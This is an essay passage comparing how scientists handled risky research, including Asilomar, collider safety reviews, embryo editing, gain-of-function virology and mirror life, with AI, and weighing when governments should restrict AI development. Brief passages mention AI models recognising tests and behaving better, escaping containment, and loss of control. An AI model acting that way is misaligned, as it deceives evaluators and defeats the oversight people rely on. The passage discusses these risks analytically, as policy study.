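The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out what the organisers took to be the agreed position. It described four levels of containment, with stricter levels for experiments of higher estimated risk. Moving DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. Work that might seriously endanger the public required air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. For the riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory, an idea that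 Sydney Brenner of Cambridge championed at the meeting. Some experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, had to wait.

The participants thought these safeguards were enough for most experiments to resume, though they acknowledged that no containment procedures could "anticipate all situations". They expected estimates of the risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first". The rules would be strictest at the beginning and change as evidence came in.

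The biologists faced the problem that Ball raises about superintelligence, because the experiments they feared were also the ones that could show whether the fear was justified. Graded containment let them learn from the safest experiments first and do riskier ones in organisms that would probably die if they escaped, so they didn't have to settle the whole question in advance.

The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the NIH relaxed them over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation to the end of 1978.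 By then, scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth had concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming dangerous.

Evidence was only one reason for the change. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape the American rules and later loosen them, partly because its members feared European laboratories would fall behind. The rules changed so fast that a new high-containment facility in Heidelberg soon became obsolete, which was a fairly small loss for having been too careful.

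Some critics objected at the time that the scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. Molecular biologists were among the signatories, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg had invited people for their expertise or involvement in the research, but some relevant experience was missing. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which members of one panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. Grace notes that the organisers also excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. The conference therefore dealt with whether laboratories could contain the new organisms, not whether anyone should develop the technology.

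Self-protection may also explain part of the agreement. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and outside regulation. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to unite and show the world that they could finish what they had begun. But many of the same scientists had raised the alarm and stopped their own experiments when nobody could have forced them to. Their consensus did not satisfy the public, and years of town meetings, lawsuits and draft legislation followed.

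### Particle colliders

Physicists came much closer to a sufficient condition. A collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared that the collisions might destroy the planet by creating a black hole, a *strangelet* (a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself), or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light.

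*The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the concern about black holes back to 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island was about to start up. Physicists answered the fear of strangelets in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, partly with theory and partly with evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic rays (fast particles from space).

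CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned two safety reviews of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). For the second, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, worked out how often nature had already done what the LHC would do:

1. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over the life of the experiments.
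2. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.
3. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so the Sun has been through about a billion such programmes.
4. Across all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹.

If high-energy collisions could destroy a planet in any way, including one nobody has imagined, they should have destroyed a great many planets and stars by now. This argument therefore works without a list of dangers, which an AI safety case needs.

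The argument does require the LHC's collisions to resemble nature's in every way that matters, and there is a difference. A cosmic ray hits matter that is almost at rest, so anything it creates flies on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues dealt with this in stages:

- Tiny black holes should decay almost immediately.
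- If they didn't decay, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and neither has come to any harm.
- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have stopped them, and those stars still exist.

The five reviewers concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. Four of them worked at CERN, so they would fail Tegmark's test of independence. However, the reviewers relied on published physics and on stars that anyone can observe, so a physicist with no connection to CERN could check every step.

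### The chance that the argument is wrong

A strong argument for safety can still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their figure holds only if their reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

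Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw alone then contributes a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Lowering the reported risk to one in a trillion would barely change that total.

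A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical journals, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also be wrong without being retracted. An influential analysis of strangelets needed about 30 steps to show that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the risk the analysis reported.

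The argument turned out to have a flaw that the experts who approved the collider had missed. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody lives on a planet that didn't survive. Their own estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake did no harm.

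*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same criticism to the LHC. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in a chain of reasoning, or even in its arithmetic.

Ord and colleagues address the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since any argument that something is safe could be wrong. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. They also consider that they may be mistaken, but even if there were a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million.

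Independent arguments are the best protection against a flaw in any one of them. Ord and colleagues praise the staged reasoning about black holes, in which each stage still works if the one before it fails. They also recommend having one team assess the risk and another demonstrate it, much as Clymer and colleagues later recommended for AI. They did not think the 2008 review should settle whether the LHC was safe. The collider went ahead anyway and has run for years. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also applies to treating the Earth's survival as evidence that the collider is safe, since nobody would be left to observe the alternative.

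The possibility of a flaw matters much more for AI. If the physicists' reasoning was wrong, there was still little reason to expect a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, but the risk would be 5 per cent if the argument failed. That 5 per cent is the median that Grace's respondents gave for extinction or something as bad. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the total risk is about 1 in 20,000. A one in ten chance, which may be more realistic in such a young field, raises it to about 1 in 200.

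### Editing human embryos

The Future of Life Institute's two conditions, a scientific consensus and public buy-in, have a close precedent in *germline editing*, which means making changes to a person's DNA that their descendants can inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR had made this much easier, and in the spring of 2015 Chinese researchers reported using it on non-viable human embryos, with many unintended effects. That December, the organising committee of an international summit in Washington wrote that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until scientists had resolved the relevant questions about safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee, chaired by David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, judged that no proposed use met these conditions.

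They did not specify whose consensus would count or who would decide that it existed, and nobody could enforce their conditions worldwide. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

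Scientific bodies had already begun to relax the social condition. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies asked for continuing public participation, without requiring a consensus. The second summit opened in Hong Kong just after He Jiankui's announcement. Its organisers thought the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but they called for a responsible path towards them. In 2020 an international commission recommended extensive public discussion before any country decided whether to permit germline editing.

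Others wanted to keep the original test. In 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists proposed a worldwide moratorium. After it ended, a country would be able to allow a particular use only if, among other things, it had found broad consensus among its own people. Limiting the question to one country made it easier to answer, but someone would still have to decide when the agreement was broad enough.

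The safety condition held up better than the requirement for public consensus. The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, could compare the latest experiments with a technical standard, and they concluded that the techniques still fell short. Nobody had a comparable way to tell whether society agreed, which probably helps to explain why official bodies came to require discussion instead.

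### Making viruses more dangerous

Virus researchers have spent nearly fifteen years on a similar problem without reaching agreement. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days to allow public discussion. The pause lasted about a year, and the researchers ended it only for countries whose governments had decided on safety rules. They thought those rules were good enough, but many other scientists disagreed.

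In October 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, with a review of each proposal. Experts had studied the risks in the meantime without reaching a consensus, and their published estimates of the chance that such work would cause a pandemic differed by several orders of magnitude. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, acknowledge that episodes like this seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they take the early DNA guidelines as evidence that self-regulation is feasible.

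The present policy is much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Research loses federal funding if it has a substantial risk of achieving any of them and could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, ideally within 90 days. Anyone who fails to report prohibited work may lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. The government holds that nobody should do the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", so better safeguards might not change its decision.

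The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy's wording could make it either too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold until agencies issue detailed guidance, which is due in January 2027. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), other experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Most privately funded research has remained outside federal policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

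Agreement has been hard to reach partly because an experiment of this kind often succeeds only by producing the dangerous virus, so researchers cannot easily work up to it through harmless steps. The suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory has also made the subject politically charged. And scientists on each side can point to lives at stake, from an accident or from an outbreak nobody was ready for.

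### Mirror life

Biologists agreed much faster about mirror life. In every known organism, proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that attack bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

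In December 2024, dozens of experts, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would act as "an invasive species across many ecosystems" and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. They thought nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the Future of Life Institute's letter does.

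Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* that had already warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. Contact between fields seems to have changed minds. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* recounts that enthusiasm faded when the synthetic biologists who hoped to make mirror bacteria discussed the plan with other scientists. The hopeful assumption that mirror bacteria would starve without mirror-image food was doubtful, because some bacteria can live on light, carbon dioxide and simple minerals, which have no handedness.

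According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, several of the scientists who warned about mirror life had worked towards it themselves before deciding against it, and they knew of nobody still trying to make a mirror bacterium. Their warning is more convincing because they gave up their own projects. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have since refused to fund work to create mirror organisms, and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 also rules out federal funding for mirror organisms.

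Scientists still disagree, however, about earlier-stage research, such as making mirror proteins, which could be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to Science Focus. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, while Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want American policymakers to work on legislation and treaties at the same time because these take so long. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist and co-author of the warning, told the AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

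### What helped agreement form, and whether AI has it

Scientists found it easier to agree when they could test how the harm would happen. Much of the worry about recombinant DNA was that a laboratory strain could become dangerous or pass its new genes to other bacteria, which microbiologists could investigate. Researchers can also test some of the ways AI might do harm, such as whether a model can break out of a particular container or help a beginner make a pathogen. But an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which *E. coli* cannot do. Biologists were also still using the same strain when they relaxed the rules in 1978, whereas AI companies replace their models several times over a similar period.

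Small, reversible steps let the biologists begin before they had all the answers. AI developers can likewise increase a model's abilities gradually and test it with a few staff before a public release. OpenAI's reviews before each stage resemble the containment levels from Asilomar. However, a developer has to estimate the risk before it can choose the right containment, and OpenAI misjudged the risk before the attack on Hugging Face. AI also has no good equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. A stolen or escaped model could run on any computers that were powerful enough, unless they had the kind of chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

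The biologists gave up relatively little by stopping. The 1974 moratorium lasted only seven months and covered only certain experiments, and some scientists estimated that mirror life was still more than ten years away.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, which gives that estimate, adds that creating mirror life would take a lot of time and money. AI companies, by contrast, already earn large revenues from the technology they would have to restrain. The online proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* takes the biologists' decision on mirror life as a model. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI for some months if enough colleagues at every leading company promised the same. This might work, as the biologists' decision did, because the people who stop are the ones who know how to do the research. But the proposal acknowledges that they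 could lose their jobs, that foreign researchers in the United States could lose their visas, and that researchers in China might face worse.

AI falls furthest short of these other fields in its theory of the hazard. Physicists could compare the LHC with cosmic rays because they knew that energy was what mattered, and biologists could predict what a mirror bacterium might do from the shapes of its molecules. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect trouble from advanced AI, but nobody can use it to calculate how much trouble, or at what level of ability it would start. But the biologists at Asilomar had little theory either, and Grace does not think their risks were obviously simpler to evaluate than AI's. The biologists did at least know that the harm to expect was disease, which doctors had long experience of controlling with gloves and quarantine.

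Nor does AI have anything like the cosmic rays. No one can point to billions of years in which superintelligent machines did no damage.

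## Do binding restrictions on AI research need an expert consensus behind them?

Governments can restrict research without waiting for experts to agree that it is dangerous, and they have sometimes done so. Experts disagreed about the risk of certain virus experiments when the US government stopped funding them in 2014, and they still disagreed when funding resumed three years later. A restriction on AI research could likewise be reasonable while experts disagree about the danger, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

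### Who has to prove what

A government can leave AI unrestricted until experts agree that it is dangerous, or prohibit it until they agree that it is safe. Suppose that a consensus means 90 per cent agreement and that every expert considers development either safe enough or too dangerous.

| Experts who think development is safe enough | If restricting requires consensus on danger | If permitting requires consensus on safety |
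|---|---|---|
| 10% or fewer | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Between 10% and 90% | Allowed | Prohibited |
| 90% or more | Allowed | Allowed |

The burden of proof matters only when experts disagree, which is the middle row. But that disagreement could last for decades, and surveys of AI researchers show no sign of it ending soon.

Whether experts must agree before AI is restricted or before it is permitted also affects who gains from prolonging the argument. If they must agree that AI is dangerous before it is restricted, a company can protect its business by funding research that casts doubt on the danger. A group that wants a permanent ban can likewise fund research that casts doubt on the safeguards if experts must agree that AI is safe before it is permitted.

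The Future of Life Institute's letter puts the burden of proof on developers. Its signatories want a prohibition now, although researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A legislature could instead require consensus before either adding or lifting restrictions, but then the outcome would depend on which law was in force when the disagreement began.

### A simple model of the decision

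Suppose that unrestricted development leads to a catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. The catastrophe would be a loss of *L*. Stopping brings neither, so its value is zero. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and stopping is better when this is negative, which means when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *L* is 19 times *B*, stopping is better whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 5 per cent. The formula can also be rearranged to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for people with different estimates of its probability to favour stopping. The estimates in the table answer slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough.

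| Probability of catastrophe | Whose estimate | Stopping is better if *L* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Dean Ball, in 2025 | about 10,000 times *B* |
| 0.12% | Median sceptic in the eight-week study | about 830 times *B* |
| 5% | Median researcher in Grace's survey | 19 times *B* |
| 20% | Median concerned participant in the eight-week study | 4 times *B* |

People whose probability estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 could therefore support the same ban if they all thought losing humanity was more than 10,000 times as bad as missing the benefits of AI. Others could agree on the probability but disagree about the ban because they value the benefits differently.

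An official can weight each group's estimate by how likely it is to be right, without choosing between them. Suppose the official gives the sceptics' estimate a nine in ten chance of being right and the concerned group's a one in ten chance. The combined estimate is about 2.1 per cent, so stopping is better if *L* is more than about 46 times *B*. The combined estimate is almost eighteen times the sceptics' estimate, even though the official thinks the concerned group is probably mistaken. This is the main reason a government might act before experts agree on the danger.

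Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. They consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. They also think a restriction could become unworkable while governments wait for clearer evidence. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous abilities, and once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Meanwhile, AI chips spread to more places, and some states may build secret facilities.

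Some politicians and campaigners also want to act before the evidence is complete. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), members of Congress from both parties wrote in September that recent incidents were "warning shots" and that Congress should respond before a true catastrophe. Miotti wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

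The model's obvious weakness is that nobody can measure the ratio of *L* to *B*. If *L* includes the loss of every future generation, it may be so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe justifies stopping, and the same reasoning would forbid many other things. *B* could be enormous too, since advanced AI might prevent a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

### Restrictions that are partial, temporary or one-sided

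A real restriction would probably leave some risk and delay the benefits of AI rather than eliminate them. Suppose it lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, and the delay costs a share *d* of the benefit. The restriction is then worthwhile when

*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*) × *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *L* is again 19 times *B*, a delay that gives up a fifth of the benefit is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one percentage point. A permanent ban, which gives up the whole benefit, has to reduce the risk by nearly five points. So a government needs much less evidence of danger to justify a temporary restriction than a permanent one, provided the delay makes AI safer.

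Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on this last point. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change that probability. In September, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

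A restriction in one country may achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects a pause for this reason. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

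If Bessent is right and Chinese developers would also be less careful, *q* could be higher than *p*. If it is, a halt by the United States alone would be a mistake, and a larger *L* would make it a worse one. So even unanimous agreement among experts that AI is dangerous would not justify a restriction that failed to reduce the danger. However, Bessent's objection doesn't apply to a halt that both countries accept and can verify. As a small start, according to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

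*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a halt that would depend less on trust. Factories would switch from making chips that can train AI to making chips that can only run approved models. Nobody could use the new chips to build more capable AI, even if they stole or smuggled them. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Even if they did, the remaining chips would become more useful as researchers found more efficient ways to train AI.

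### Why restrict research as well as computing power

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They would still restrict AI research because better algorithms could keep improving AI if a law limited only computing power.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at their agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a system that would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. The agreement would also leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within about two and a half years, one chip could do what 16 did before. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller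 machines and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

Later figures make the problem look worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about a year and a half, and five years of progress would make algorithms almost 7,800 times more efficient. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in AI's abilities.

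These rates may be too high for a world with strict limits on computing power, because researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on chips would therefore slow research, though nobody knows by how much.

Scher and colleagues give two other reasons for restricting research. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, which would give inspectors little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needed far fewer chips.

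They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for safe applications such as self-driving cars. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

This part of the plan is weaker now than when it was written. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, a list of skilled people no longer covers everyone who could break the rules. Governments would also have to control what people do with existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and acknowledged that such controls would be more invasive than limits on training.

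### The case for waiting or doing less

Critics of restriction doubt that anyone knows *p* well enough to use it in a formula. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a risk. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. Extinction from AI has no comparable record or theory, so experts can rely only on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers that others have no good reason to accept.

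Expert estimates of the risk from AI are unstable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. He may have had different periods in mind, but a regulator could reach different decisions depending on which figure it used.

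This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it doesn't show that development should continue. A government that permits development is also relying on a judgement about the risk, even if it is unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict freedom. That view is defensible, but it is a judgement about values that better forecasts would not settle.

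The same disagreement underlies the debate about "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, including Narayanan, called for AI policy to follow scientific understanding of the risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. Researchers can more easily document harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and AI companies control much of the relevant information. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

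Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments obtain evidence. Bommasani's group also wanted more transparency from companies, so the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. A law that makes companies disclose what they know should not have to wait for a consensus on danger, because outside experts may be unable to reach one without that disclosure.

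Another objection is that requiring consensus on safety could block development permanently. Suppose 85 per cent of experts put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the other 15 per cent put it at 10 per cent. The average is about 1.6 per cent. If *L* is 19 times *B*, going ahead is better, but a rule requiring 90 per cent agreement would keep the ban in place. Requiring consensus on danger can cause the opposite mistake. If the proportions were reversed, the average would be about 8.5 per cent and stopping would be better, but development would continue because only 85 per cent of experts thought it too dangerous.

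Some critics of a pause on AI research worry more about how it would be enforced than about the evidence for it. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules but now wants "a more blunt intervention" because companies had blocked those rules for years. He would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models while they fixed weaknesses in them. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

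Hodak's description seems exaggerated for the first years of the pause Hendrycks proposes. The largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips in big data centres, which inspectors can monitor without watching ordinary people. His description becomes more plausible as algorithms improve and smaller machines become dangerous. Restricting research would delay those improvements, but it would require governments to watch researchers instead. A long pause would therefore probably need more surveillance than a short one.

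Governments could misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. They suggest keeping the powers narrow and open to scrutiny, and having several countries share authority over the restrictions. However, the agreement they propose would give most of the authority to the United States and China, which may not reassure people who distrust both governments.

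A restriction on research would also limit *freedom of inquiry*, the freedom to investigate a question and publish the answer. Rules for dangerous biology mostly concern what people do with physical organisms, whereas much AI research consists of mathematics and code. The United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research, but open publication has been normal in AI. A restriction could also hinder safety work, because researchers who learn how to train a model more reliably may also make it more capable.

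Restrictions would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many more people would die if AI were delayed by even one year.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. If they are right, a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year, so a restriction would sacrifice less. A restriction may also be less urgent, if the same obstacles slow some of AI's harms.

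Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they don't want it to become a goal in itself. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would concentrate on *resilience* (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) and on reforming institutions. They also want to measure how close AI is to improving itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research, although AI has made rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

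People can support resilience whatever they think of the risk from AI, which gives it a political advantage. Hospitals and power companies, for example, need better defences against cyberattacks whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway AI. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to carry out than to stop, and that attackers may be ahead at first even where defenders can eventually catch up. Resilient institutions also would not make it possible to recover from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

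These objections are stronger against some restrictions than others. A duty to report incidents costs little and is easy to repeal, so a government could reasonably impose it even if only a minority of experts had warned of danger. A pause on the largest training runs needs stronger grounds, and a research ban that might last for decades needs the strongest, because it would cost more and interfere more with people's freedom.

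### What AI company employees and governments want

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026, proposes one of the less demanding measures. It says society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

The signatories did not ask for a pause, a ban or a limit on any training run, or suggest that development should wait for experts to agree. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people will survive only if they coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

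It is easier to agree on developing the tools than on using them, just as passengers who disagree about a train's speed can all want it to have brakes. In the model, developing the tools sacrifices almost none of the benefit, so it is worthwhile even if they reduce the risk only slightly. But the signatories may disagree as much as other experts do about when to use the tools.

Several company leaders have since asked for more than tools. Amodei has proposed a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has voluntarily begun the first step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full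 speed for much longer.

Ball put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at about 0.01 per cent. He has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he now warns that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". The two statements are compatible, because people could lose control of some AI agents without losing control of the world. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still want the government to act.

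Some critics doubt that AI companies mean it when they endorse regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This matters for consensus because a company can endorse regulation in general while opposing each particular law. A better test of a company's position is whether it supports a specific bill that would restrict it.

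The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can leave the accord at any time unless the White House gives it legal force, which *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported it was considering.

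### What experts cannot settle

Experts can estimate *p* and *q*, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept. Somebody with an incurable illness might accept a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for a likely cure, while a healthy parent of young children might refuse a 0.1 per cent chance. Both would be exposed to the same risk, because nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. A decision on their behalf therefore needs some form of public consent as well as expert advice.

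In 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, each with a different question.

| Pollster and month | What people were asked about | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | How fast the use of AI is moving | 59% too quickly, 33% about right |
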